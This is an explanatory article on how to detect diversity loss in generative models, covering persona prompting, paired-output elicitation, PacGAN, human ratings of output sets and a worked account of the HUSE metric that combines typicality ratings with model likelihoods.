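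In some sessions, the researchers also gave GPT-4o a persona, a short description of a person whose perspective it should adopt. The "creative" personas were fitness entrepreneurs. The researchers picked the "ordinary" ones at random from a large public collection. One was a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

| Source of ideas | Distinct combinations among all 990 ideas | Average distinct combinations among ten first ideas |
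|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 8.99 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 5.98 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 9.47 |

With ordinary personas, GPT-4o matched people on the total number of combinations. Raising the temperature didn't close the gap.

Personas made the sessions differ from each other, but the ideas within a session became more alike because the model kept returning to the same perspective. Deng and colleagues addressed this with a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which breaks a task into steps. The model first wrote short titles for its ideas, then revised them to make them more different, and only then described each idea in full. Combining this method with ordinary personas produced the most diverse ideas, more diverse than those from humans. This contradicts Axios's conclusion in 2025 that AI outputs "will always be more narrow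 than humans brainstorming together".

Without such prompting, the problem appears to have grown. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, the first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 4.22 categories, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o and 14.29 for people. Ten ideas with identical classifications would cover three categories, so the newer model's first ideas were nearly all of the same kind.

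Counting categories doesn't measure how good the ideas were, and a different classification could change the totals, though the basic findings held when another model classified the ideas. Each persona changes the prompt, so the extra variety comes from combining answers to many different prompts, and the distribution for the original prompt stays narrow. A company running a hundred sessions can assign a hundred personas, but a hundred people who each type the same plain request will still draw their ideas from that narrow distribution.

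## Can people judge diversity when shown several outputs together?

People can usually tell a varied set of outputs from a repetitive one if they see the whole set and know what kind of difference to look for. Their judgements get less reliable as sets grow, and bad writing seems to make a set look less varied than it is. Small sets are also limited as samples, because five outputs give little evidence of whether a model can produce ten good answers or a hundred.

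### What a second output adds

Suppose a rater sees two independent outputs for the same prompt and says whether they are the same answer. Over many pairs, the share that raters call "same" directly estimates the collision probability. In the ten-answer example, that share would be about 10% for model A and 100% for model B. The rater doesn't need to know how many answers exist or how good they are.

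Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, prove how much the second output matters. They study loss functions, which score a reported number against data. A loss function elicits a property of a distribution if reporting the true value gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error, for example, elicits the mean. To elicit the collision probability, they use the loss

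(r − s)²,

where r is the reported number and s is 1 if two observations match and 0 if they don't. The expected loss is lowest when r equals the chance of a match, so one number and two observations are enough.

No such shortcut exists for single observations. The theorem concerns the 2-norm of a distribution, which is the square root of the collision probability. A loss function that scores one observation at a time requires as many reported numbers as a description of the whole distribution, which is one fewer than the number of possible answers. That is nine numbers for the ten-answer example and unmanageably many for a story prompt.

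This is partly due to the linearity that limits average ratings. A single-observation loss can elicit a property directly only if mixing two distributions with the same value of the property always gives a distribution with that value. The collision probability fails this condition because mixing two models that each repeat a different answer lowers it.

People can still detect diversity loss from single outputs, consistent with the theorem, if they write down which answer each output gives. They will soon notice that all the outputs they have seen from model B give the same answer. This works because they are recording the distribution of answers, which can't be recovered from a quality score of 4.5.

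Both outputs also have to answer the same prompt. *Multi-Observation Regression* (Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) points out that most datasets have only one observation per input and proposes grouping observations from similar inputs. An evaluator could try this on an archive of single replies, such as Arena's, by pairing replies to nearly identical prompts. But the method relies on similar inputs having similar distributions of outcomes, and the paper shows that it needs far more data as the inputs vary in more ways. Prompts vary in many ways, so asking the model for a second output is much easier.

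### Missing answers and uneven ones

Researchers in image generation arrived at the same idea through generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator classifies each image as real or generated. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator several images at once, either all real or all generated, and had it classify the group as a whole.

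They illustrate the benefit with a target distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1. One generator never produces a number below 0.2, so it misses 20% of the target. Another covers the whole range but produces only 30% of its numbers in the lower half. On single samples, both generators are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target, and even an ideal discriminator would be wrong 40% of the time with either one.

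Pairs of outputs distinguish the two generators. A pair from the target has a 36% chance of including at least one number below 0.2, while a pair from the first generator never does, so the distance rises to 0.36. Pairs from the uneven generator differ most from the target's in how often both numbers fall in the upper half, which happens 49% of the time instead of 25%, so the distance is only 0.24. The same calculation works for larger groups.

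| Samples judged together | Distance for the generator that misses 20% | Distance for the uneven generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Lin and colleagues prove that if two distributions are 0.2 apart on single samples, they are at most 1 − 0.8ᵐ apart on groups of m samples. The generator with the missing range reaches that limit, so judging in groups penalises it as heavily as possible.

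The method also worked in training. In one experiment, each target image combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN produced an average of 314 of them. The average rose to 928 when the discriminator judged images in pairs, but only to 966 when it judged them in groups of four.

A human rater is at a disadvantage to these discriminators, which learn from many of the generator's outputs. Like the judge in Hashimoto and colleagues' example, a rater who knows only which answers are acceptable would find nothing wrong with single outputs from the first generator. Pairs contain more information about what is missing, but the toy example doesn't show that people would notice it.

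### How many outputs a set needs

If a model has ten equally likely answers, a set of five outputs contains at least one repeat about 70% of the time. If it has a hundred, the figure is about 10%. The set contains an average of 4.1 different answers in the first case and 4.9 in the second. A rater who sees one set of five will therefore spot model B immediately but will struggle to tell a model with ten answers from one with a hundred.

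Using more prompts helps here, though not with pointwise ratings. Five outputs for each of 100 prompts give 1,000 pairs from the same prompt. About 100 of those pairs would match if the model had ten equally likely answers per prompt, and about 10 if it had a hundred. The evaluator learns how much the model repeats itself on average, but still can't say much about any particular prompt.

Arora and Zhang's birthday-paradox test uses repeats to estimate how many different images a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. Similarly, if batches of n outputs contain a repeat about half the time, the model has the equivalent of roughly 0.7n² equally likely answers. The batch size needed for an even chance of a repeat grows with the square root of the number of answers, from 13 for a hundred answers to about 120 for ten thousand and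 nearly 1,200 for a million.

Lin and colleagues measured how often a batch of 1,024 generated faces contained at least one pair of near-duplicates. For a standard GAN, the probability ranged from 42% to 100%, depending on the size of the discriminator. When the discriminator received images in pairs, the probability ranged from 0% to 33%. At this batch size, a probability of 50% would correspond to about 750,000 equally likely faces.

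A repeat is evidence that a model favours some answers, but the model may still have many others. If a model told one story 10% of the time and never repeated any of its other stories, its collision probability would be 1%, the same as for a model with a hundred equally likely stories.

People can't run a test this large unaided, because 1,024 images form more than 500,000 pairs. Software would have to find the likely matches first or group the outputs.

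### How well people rate sets of text

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested whether people can judge diversity reliably. They showed crowd workers a prompt and a set of responses to it, and asked them to rate the diversity of the set from 1 to 5. The study covered three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

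In a pilot, graduate students gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, and they had difficulty rating sets of more than ten responses. In the main study, workers first wrote their own response, so that they had to read the prompt. They then rated the quality of one response in the set, and finally rated the set's diversity, with instructions to ignore quality.

To check the ratings, Tevet and Berant needed sets whose diversity they already knew. They had other workers write five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same workers then rephrased one of their responses five times without changing its meaning. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?". The matching set contained five ways of saying "not much".

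Each task had 200 sets, and ten workers rated each set. The table shows the share of sets that the researchers could classify correctly as varied or repetitive in content, using the best possible cut-off on each measure. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Human ratings | Best automatic measure in the study | Share of distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 95% | 90% | 77% |
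| Replies to comments | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Three-word prompts | 89% | 82% | 68% |

People did better than every automatic measure, though only slightly on replies, and newer measures may have closed the gap. The accuracy may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose each cut-off to fit the data. The task was also fairly easy because it contrasted five different answers with five versions of one answer, whereas many real sets would fall in between.

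Tevet and Berant also asked workers to rate content separately from form, which is how a response expresses its content. Content ratings predicted the type of set about as accurately as ratings of general diversity. Form ratings should have been similar for both types of set, since the writers had varied their wording in both. They predicted the type correctly only 65% of the time for story endings and 68% for three-word prompts, but 79% for replies, almost as often as the general ratings.

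This suggests that workers had trouble separating a reply's wording from its content. Some of the overlap may be real, because it is almost impossible to vary content without varying form. Tevet and Berant conclude that people can't effectively judge different aspects of diversity. But none of the sets had deliberately uniform wording, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people detect differences in form alone.

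In another test, Tevet and Berant had language models generate sets of outputs at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, then checked whether diversity scores rose with temperature. The rank correlation with temperature was between 0.69 and 0.81 for human ratings, depending on the task, and between 0.76 and 0.91 for the share of distinct word sequences. They infer that temperature mostly changes wording and has less effect on meaning.

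Another possible explanation is that quality affects how people judge diversity. In one example, a low temperature produced the ending "It was a fire" four times out of five, while a high temperature produced "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". Such nonsense adds to diversity when measured by a simple count of word sequences, but a person may not see it as variety, even when told to ignore quality.

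Workers also rated the similarity of every pair of replies in sets of five. The average rating for each set correlated with temperature at 0.74, compared with 0.81 when workers rated the set as a whole, and the pairwise ratings cost three times as much to collect. So although pairs are enough in theory, people may judge better when they see the whole set. The comparison isn't decisive, because workers gave graded similarity scores instead of answering "same or different", and temperature is an imperfect standard for diversity.

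Rating sets requires many judgements, however the question is worded. Tevet and Berant found that results became stable only with about 200 sets and ten ratings per set, or 2,000 judgements for each task.

### The pull of quality in story ratings

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) collected separate ratings of quality and diversity for sets of stories. They compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to write more varied fiction. Their method, DivLM, rewards a group of stories for differing in genre, style, tone and the names of characters and places. The other two, DQO and DDPO, came from earlier research.

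Each model wrote five stories for each of 30 prompts. Three evaluators read each set of five and gave it one score for quality and one for diversity, both from 1 to 5.

| Training method | Average quality | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |

DivLM and DQO are almost tied on quality but more than a point apart on diversity. An evaluator with only the quality scores would have no reason to prefer one over the other. This is similar to the ten-answer example, except that here readers saw the outputs together and could report the difference.

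The result for DDPO is harder to interpret. DivLM's lead over DDPO in diversity was only 10.5% on the researchers' automatic score but 31% on human ratings. DDPO's stories scored slightly higher than DivLM's on a measure of how much they differed in meaning, but DDPO's stories were badly written and fewer than 2% were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that evaluators were reluctant to call a set diverse when the individual stories were poor.

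That explanation fits Tevet and Berant's pilot, but the story study didn't test it. The evaluators might instead have noticed similarities missed by the automatic score, which covered only genre, style, tone and names. To separate the two explanations, researchers could worsen the prose in a varied set of stories without changing the plots or characters, then see whether evaluators rated the set less diverse.

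If quality does affect the ratings, whether that is a fault depends on their purpose. Tevet and Berant wanted to measure diversity alone, so they told workers to ignore quality. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos think automatic measures might match human judgement better if they took quality into account. Diversity loss, as defined earlier, concerns distinct good answers, so five different but unreadable stories shouldn't count as five answers. But if a single score mixes quality with diversity, a fall could mean either that the stories became more alike or that they became worse. Evaluators could keep the two separate by first marking the acceptable outputs and then counting the different ones among them.

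### Image grids and the wording of the question

People can take in a set of images much faster than a set of stories. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. With ordinary random noise, these models often produce nearly identical pictures for the same prompt, so the researchers adjusted the noise to make four pictures differ from each other.

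Participants compared two grids of four images each and chose the one with "higher variety". The study used 80 prompts, each naming a single object, and collected ten choices for every pair of grids. Across three image generators, participants chose the adjusted grids over ordinary sampling in 85% to 90% of comparisons, and over an earlier method for increasing variety in 66% to 91%. The 66% came from the generator where automatic measures also showed the smallest difference between the two methods.

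Harrington and colleagues also compared different measures of variety while adjusting the noise. Participants preferred grids optimised with a measure of the whole set over grids optimised for the average difference between pairs. One very unusual image can raise that average even if the other three are almost the same. Like Tevet and Berant's comparison, this suggests that an average over pairs can miss something people see in a whole set.

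The researchers in the image study didn't examine whether quality influenced participants' judgements of variety. Quality probably varied too little to have much effect, because automatic scores for how well the images matched their prompts were similar across the methods.

The wording of the question can matter a lot. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) built sets of images that varied in one chosen attribute, in the kind of object shown, or in both. If the attribute were colour, for instance, apples of several colours should count as more diverse than several kinds of red fruit. Expert raters then said which of two sets was more diverse, or that they were equally diverse.

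| Question | Correct with 4 images per set | Correct with 8 images per set |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in the named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |

The experts may have been able to see variety despite the figures in the first row, because the question was vague. Someone who considers several kinds of fruit more diverse than several apples has given a reasonable answer, but the study counted it as wrong. Harrington and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by showing the same kind of object in both grids. They also had no answer key, so they measured people's preferences rather than their accuracy.

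The fall in accuracy from 82.5% to 53.3% in the second row is a clearer sign of difficulty, because the raters knew which attribute to judge and still did much worse with eight images than with four. When Albuquerque and colleagues asked them to count the different values of the attribute in each set before comparing the sets, accuracy on sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

Counting also shows where raters and researchers disagree about what makes outputs different. One set of chair pictures was meant to be highly varied, but every rater counted only three or four types. The researchers had requested materials such as metal, iron and aluminium, which looked much the same in the pictures.

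The team ran a larger comparison of five image generators in which they named the attribute and included the counting step. Each comparison used sets of eight images and five raters. Including the pilots, 20 people made 24,591 judgements. Agreement between raters was high, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 in every comparison (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Each judgement took 32 seconds on average. Reading two sets of eight short stories would take far longer, and a rater would have to remember the first story while reading the last.

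## How does adding model likelihoods to human ratings reveal diversity loss?

Researchers can learn how varied a model's answers are without asking anyone to read a set of them, because they can calculate the probability the model assigns to any text. If a model writes one good headline far more often than people would, and almost never writes others that people write, its output distribution is narrower than theirs. HUSE, a test Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines these probabilities with human ratings of single outputs.

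### What likelihoods measure on their own

The likelihood of a text is the probability that a model assigns to it. Researchers can calculate it even for text the model didn't write, so they can find out how likely the model was to produce an answer written by a person.

The usual summary of these likelihoods is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token)),

where the sum runs over the N tokens in a collection of reference texts. Lower values are better. A model has low perplexity only if it gives every reference text a reasonable probability, so perplexity responds to missing answers. Model B in the ten-answer example gives nine of the ten answers a probability of zero, so its perplexity on a collection that includes all ten is infinite.

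Perplexity is a poor measure of quality, however. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that if a perfect model lost the ability to produce one of the test sentences, its perplexity would become infinite, although nobody reading its output would notice a difference. Perplexity also barely penalises a model that sometimes writes badly. If a perfect model started to write nonsense half the time, the probability of each reference sentence would halve, which would raise perplexity by only 3.5% for sentences of 20 tokens. Even if 99 outputs in 100 were nonsense, which a human rater would notice almost immediately, perplexity would rise by only 26%.

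### The best possible judge

HUSE starts from the guessing game described earlier, in which half the texts come from a model and half from the reference distribution. The earlier judge knew only which answers were acceptable. Here the judge knows exactly how often each source produces every possible text, so no other judge could have a lower error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues define L* as twice this judge's error rate. Random guessing is wrong half the time, so L* ranges from 0, when the two distributions have no text in common, to 1, when they are identical.

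L* is also equal to 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions. To see why, take a single prompt and let M be the set of texts that the model produces more often than the reference does. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to M, and r the total probability that the reference gives to it. The best judge guesses "model" for texts in M and "reference" for everything else, and can go wrong in two ways:

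- the text is a reference text that falls in M, which happens with probability r/2;
- the text is a model text that falls outside M, which happens with probability (1 − m)/2.

Doubling the sum of these gives

L* = r + (1 − m) = 1 − (m − r).

The difference m − r equals the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between the two distributions. Within M, the differences add up to m − r. Outside M, the reference's probabilities exceed the model's by the same total, because each distribution's probabilities add up to 1. The full sum is therefore 2(m − r), and half of it is m − r.

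In the proof, total variation distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. For models A and B, the gap is largest for the set containing only answer 1. Model B gives this set a probability of 1 and model A gives it 0.1, so the distance is 0.9.

With many prompts, L* is 1 minus the average distance across them. A model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt will therefore have a low L* when people's answers vary, even if its answers to different prompts have nothing in common.

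### Why two numbers are enough

Nobody has access to the best possible judge, and training a substitute is hard. A classifier that reads whole texts has to learn which of the many features of language matter. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that this may be nearly as difficult as generating good text, and note that earlier evaluation models of this kind didn't generalise well. Estimating total variation distance directly from samples is also impractical, because there are so many possible texts.

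Their solution relies on the fact that the best judge doesn't need to read the text. Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference produces text y in response to the prompt, and p_model(y) for the probability that the model does. Both sources are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the chance that y came from the reference is

p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + p_model(y)).

The best guess is "reference" when y is more likely than not to have come from the reference, which happens exactly when p_ref(y) is greater than p_model(y). Grammar, subject and style can affect the guess only by affecting these two probabilities. Someone who knew only these two numbers would therefore make the same guesses as the best possible judge and have the same error rate.

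A judge with less information can do no better than this. If a judge sees only some summary of each text, such as its average rating, twice the lowest error rate will be at least L*, and adding a second measurement can only bring it down or leave it unchanged. This puts the different kinds of evaluation in order:

ratings alone ≥ ratings and likelihoods ≥ L*.

A low score on any of these measures proves that the model differs from the reference. A high score is weaker evidence, because the measurements may have missed a difference. Pointwise ratings are at the top of this order, so they make the model look best.

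The measurements don't have to be exact. Taking the logarithm of a probability loses nothing, for example, because anyone can reverse it. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an imperfect measurement can inflate the score. If the measurements lack I bits of the information in the true probabilities about the best judge's guess, the score is at most

L* + 2(1 − 2^(−I)).

With a tenth of a bit missing, the score could be up to 0.13 too high.

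### Replacing the unknown probability with a typicality rating

Software can calculate p_model, but p_ref is unknown because there is no record of how often people in general would write a particular headline for a particular story. To estimate it, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 workers per text on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how typical the text was. The six options ranged from "Very Typical", for something a worker would expect to see all the time, to "Invalid", for a text with clear factual or grammatical errors, and included "Rare", for a correct but surprising response. They used the average of the 20 answers in place of log p_ref.

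This is still a pointwise rating, because each judgement concerns one text. But the question is about how common a text is, and a brilliant headline that few editors would think of should get a low score. (Whether raters also favour typical text when asked about quality is a separate matter.)

To test whether people can judge typicality, the researchers used sentences from Reddit, where they could count how often each one appeared. They chose Reddit because workers know the site and its short comments vary widely in frequency. The average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the true frequency, across sentences posted anywhere from once to many thousands of times. This is strong evidence that people can judge the typicality of short comments, but longer texts seldom recur word for word, so they cannot be checked this way.

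HUSE divides the model's log-likelihood of a text by the text's length. Every additional word multiplies the total probability by a number below 1, so without this step a long headline would look improbable just because of its length. The researchers justify this step by noting that it gave lower scores than the undivided probability. In principle, every choice of measurements gives a score of at least L*, so a lower score is a closer estimate of L*.

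Workers earned one dollar for rating 25 texts, so 20 ratings for each of 200 texts would cost $160 before the marketplace's fees. Hashimoto and colleagues estimate that up to 20% of the responses were low quality, but found no sign that these errors depended on which sentence a worker was rating. Such random errors make the two sources harder to tell apart, so they tend to raise the score and make the model look better.

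### From ratings and likelihoods to a score

The calculation has five steps.

1. For each of n prompts, the evaluator collects one reference text and one model output.
2. Workers rate the typicality of all 2n texts, and software calculates the model's length-adjusted log-likelihood for each, including those that people wrote.
3. The evaluator treats each text as a point on a graph, with its likelihood on one axis and its average rating on the other, and rescales the axes so that both measurements vary by the same amount.
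4. A classifier takes each point in turn, ignores its label, finds the 16 nearest other points and predicts the source that most of them came from. The share of wrong predictions is the leave-one-out error.
5. Twice this error is the HUSE score.

An evaluator who knew both probabilities exactly would not need a classifier and could simply guess the source with the larger one. But a typicality rating of 4.3 and a log-likelihood of −0.9 are on different scales, so the evaluator has to estimate the boundary between the two sources from data. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour method because it needs no training and, with enough data, can fit a boundary of any shape. It would work very poorly on raw text, but it works well with two numbers per text.

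The evaluator then repeats steps 3 to 5 with the ratings alone. The result is HUSE-Q, the quality score. The diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to interpret:

(1 − HUSE-Q) + (1 − HUSE-D) = 1 − HUSE.

The right-hand side is the model's total shortfall from a perfect score. The left-hand side splits this shortfall into what the classifier can detect from ratings alone and what it can detect only when it also has the likelihoods. The researchers reason that people can spot bad text without the likelihoods, so anything the likelihoods add must come from a lack of diversity.

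*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, contrasts HUSE with ADEM, an earlier metric that uses a model trained on human judgements to score chatbot replies. HUSE needs new human ratings for every model it evaluates, but it doesn't depend on a trained scorer generalising to outputs unlike its training data.

### The ten-answer example

Suppose people give each of the ten answers 10% of the time, as model A does, and this is the reference distribution. An evaluator collects 100 reference answers and 100 outputs from model B, and raters rate all ten answers as equally typical.

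With ratings alone, all 200 points are in the same place, so the classifier can do no better than chance. Its error is 0.5, which gives Model B a HUSE-Q of 1, a perfect quality score.

Likelihoods split the points into two groups. All 100 of model B's outputs are answer 1, to which model B gives a probability of 1. About 10 of the reference answers are also answer 1, so they are in the same group. The other 90 have a probability of practically zero. (Zero has no logarithm, but real language models give almost any text some tiny probability.) The classifier labels the 110 points in the first group "model" and the 90 in the second "reference". It mislabels 10 of the 200 points, an error of 5%, so HUSE is 0.1. This matches the theory, since the total variation distance is 0.9. HUSE-D is then 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1.

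The table applies the same reasoning to other models, assuming unlimited data and accurate ratings.

| Model, compared with model A as the reference | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: each answer 10% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourite answer 50%, the other nine share the rest | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: favourite answer every time | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nonsense half the time, otherwise any of the ten equally | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
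| Nonsense half the time, otherwise the favourite answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The first three models differ only in diversity, and all have the same HUSE-Q. The fourth has a quality problem but no diversity problem, and the scores correctly reflect this.

The last model's good outputs are all the same answer, just like model B's, yet its HUSE-D is 0.6 instead of 0.1. The classifier can already identify half of this model's outputs as nonsense from the human ratings, so adding likelihoods improves it less. Since HUSE can't fall below zero, HUSE-D can't be lower than 1 − HUSE-Q. A high HUSE-D is therefore much stronger evidence of diversity when HUSE-Q is also high.

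### Results on four tasks

Hashimoto and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of single-sentence writing:

- headlines for news stories, using an existing model and a collection of 3.8 million stories with their headlines;
- replies to Reddit comments, using a model they trained on 37.3 million pairs of comments and replies;
- the last sentence of a short story, using a model they trained on a collection of 96,198 examples;
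- sentences in the style of news reports, written without any prompt by an existing language model.

For each setting, they collected ratings of 100 reference sentences and 100 model sentences. They sampled from the models at a temperature of 1.0, and also at lower temperatures for headlines and replies. For story endings, they also tried a retrieval method that uses a search engine to find the most similar story in the training data and copies its ending.

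| Task and method | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Reddit replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Reddit replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings, retrieval | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| News sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

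The headline results show most clearly what ratings miss. When the temperature was lowered to 0.7, a classifier using only human ratings to distinguish the model's headlines from human ones was wrong 46% of the time. An evaluator with only those ratings would conclude that the change had made the model almost as good as people. Adding model likelihoods reduced the classifier's error rate to 13%. Lowering the temperature had reduced the quality shortfall by 0.34 but increased the diversity shortfall by 0.61, so overall the model moved further from the human distribution.

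The replies show the same pattern, but less strongly. Quality improved by 0.36 and diversity fell by 0.43, so HUSE fell by only 0.07. With 200 sentences, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the difference between two such scores at about 0.09, so this fall could easily be due to chance. For headlines, the fall of 0.27 is more than three standard errors. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that lowering the temperature makes a model easier to distinguish from the reference. Their headline data support this, but their reply data mainly show a difference in diversity replacing a difference in quality.

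Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the purpose. HUSE rewards a model for matching the whole range of reference answers, but an editor who needs one headline for one story would do better with the setting that scored 0.26.

None of the methods produced convincing story endings. At temperature 1.0, a classifier using only human ratings identified the source of an ending 93% of the time. With a HUSE-Q this low, HUSE-D couldn't have been below 0.85, so the 0.91 in the table is weak evidence that the endings were diverse. Retrieval had a higher quality score, as one might expect, because people wrote its endings, though for other stories. But the search engine always returns the same ending for a given story and gives every other ending zero probability, so a classifier that also used likelihoods made virtually no mistakes. The resulting HUSE-D of 0.53 is the lowest value possible with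 a HUSE-Q of 0.47.

The model that wrote news sentences came closest to the reference, with a classifier error of 43%. Its reported HUSE-D of 1.02, however, doesn't match the formula, which gives 1 + 0.86 − 0.88 = 0.98. The subtraction may have been reversed, since swapping HUSE and HUSE-Q gives 1.02. The same figure appears in the preprint, which Hashimoto and colleagues labelled as the final version submitted to the conference, and in a different draft they put online. According to a note in the preprint, HUSE-D may exceed 1 in small samples when HUSE-Q is greater than HUSE, but by the formula this happens only when HUSE-Q is smaller. The error has no practical importance, because one misclassified sentence in 200 changes a score by 0.01, so the gap between HUSE and HUSE-Q in this task is equivalent to two sentences.

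The researchers also examined how much data the test needs by repeating it on subsets of their data. Fifty test examples were often enough. The number of raters mattered more, and more were needed when the sources were harder to tell apart. Ten raters per sentence were enough for story endings, but headlines needed more than the 20 the study used. The headline scores may therefore be somewhat too high, since averages over fewer raters contain more random error.

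At temperature 1.0, HUSE-D was above 0.9 in every task. Hashimoto and colleagues infer that human ratings alone are appropriate for systems that sample directly from the model. In their other draft, they limit this claim to models trained to maximise likelihood, meaning models trained only to predict text. Developers now train most assistants further, so the claim does not cover them. GPT-4o's tendency to answer 7, described earlier, appeared at temperature 1, so direct sampling no longer guarantees diversity.

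### A headline that the model almost never writes

The scores are averages, but the underlying graph also shows which texts revealed their source. Hashimoto and colleagues print several pairs of headlines with their measurements. Some contain a placeholder for a word outside the model's vocabulary, which raters were told to treat as a rare but suitable word.

| Type of result | Written by | Headline | Log-likelihood | Typicality |
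|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity failure | Model | Bills sack (unknown word) as president GM and general manager | −0.9 | 4.3 |
| Diversity failure | Person | NFL's Bills shake up front office | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Quality failure | Model | Two new vaccines […] were effective against go-it-alone study says | −2.3 | 2.6 |
| Quality failure | Person | New vaccines for key (unknown word) virus shown effective | −4.0 | 4.3 |
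| Indistinguishable | Model | Agassi bows out of Australian Open after injury | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Indistinguishable | Person | Agassi withdraws from Australian Open | −0.3 | 4.9 |

The first pair of headlines comes from a story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissing its president and general manager. Raters found the two headlines equally typical, so their scores don't distinguish the human headline from the model's, but the likelihoods differ greatly. If the likelihoods are natural logarithms averaged over the words, as the method suggests, the model gave each word a typical probability of about 41% in its own headline and about 0.6% in the human one. The researchers traced much of the difference to "front office", an unusual term for a team's management that the model was very unlikely to produce.

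One such headline would prove little, since any model assigns low likelihoods to some human phrases. Diversity loss shows up as a pattern across many headlines. At temperature 1.0, the classifier's boundary depended almost entirely on the ratings. Texts with low ratings usually came from the model, as in the vaccine example, and the texts the classifier couldn't separate were mostly short, predictable headlines such as "Nadal pulls out of Sydney International". At 0.9 and 0.7, the boundary became diagonal, meaning it depended on both ratings and likelihoods. Among texts that raters found equally typical, those with higher likelihoods tended to come from the model. The model's outputs at these settings are concentrated at high likelihoods, while many human headlines have lower likelihoods that the model's outputs rarely have.

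The classifier doesn't assume that a low-rated text came from a model. In their other draft, Hashimoto and colleagues include a story about emergency surgery on Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon. Raters gave the model's headline, which reported the operation, 4.9 for typicality, and the human headline, "timeline of sharon era", only 2.9. The model's headline also had a much higher likelihood, at −0.8 compared with −4.7, so a human text can stand out on both measures.

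One Agassi headline has a rating of 5.3, although the paper describes the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another. The survey offered six options, so the printed averages may be on a scale of 1 to 6. This wouldn't affect HUSE, because adding a constant to every rating leaves the distances between points unchanged.

### Why separate measurements can mislead

Before HUSE, researchers were already measuring both quality and diversity, but usually with separate tests. Hashimoto and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on text generation from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Fourteen used both human evaluation and a diversity metric, such as perplexity or a count of distinct word sequences. Six used only human evaluation, and the other six used none.

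Human ratings and perplexity together cover both quality and diversity only if they test the same system. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, papers that reported both almost always measured them on different systems. People rated text from beam search, while the perplexity came from the probabilities used for ordinary sampling. The researchers don't say how many of the fourteen papers did this.

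Beam search looks for the most probable text. At each step, it extends a small number of partial texts and keeps only the most probable results. At the end, it returns the most probable complete text it has found. It involves no random draw, so the same prompt always produces the same text, which makes any model behave something like model B. Hashimoto and colleagues left beam search out of their experiments because its outputs vary so little that HUSE would be close to zero.

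Suppose a model gives each of the ten good answers about 6% of the time, with one very slightly more common than the others. The other 40% of the time, it makes one of many different mistakes, each rare. With model A as the reference again, the scores are as follows.

| How the evaluator gets the scores | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from ordinary sampling | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both from beam search | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
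| Quality from beam search, diversity from sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row describes a perfect model, which does not exist. Users who sample from the real model get all ten answers along with many mistakes, while users who run beam search get the same good answer every time. Perplexity would give the same false reassurance, because it would be finite and quite low for the sampled model, which gives every good answer a reasonable probability. It would be infinite for the beam search outputs that people rated, because nine of the ten reference answers can never appear.

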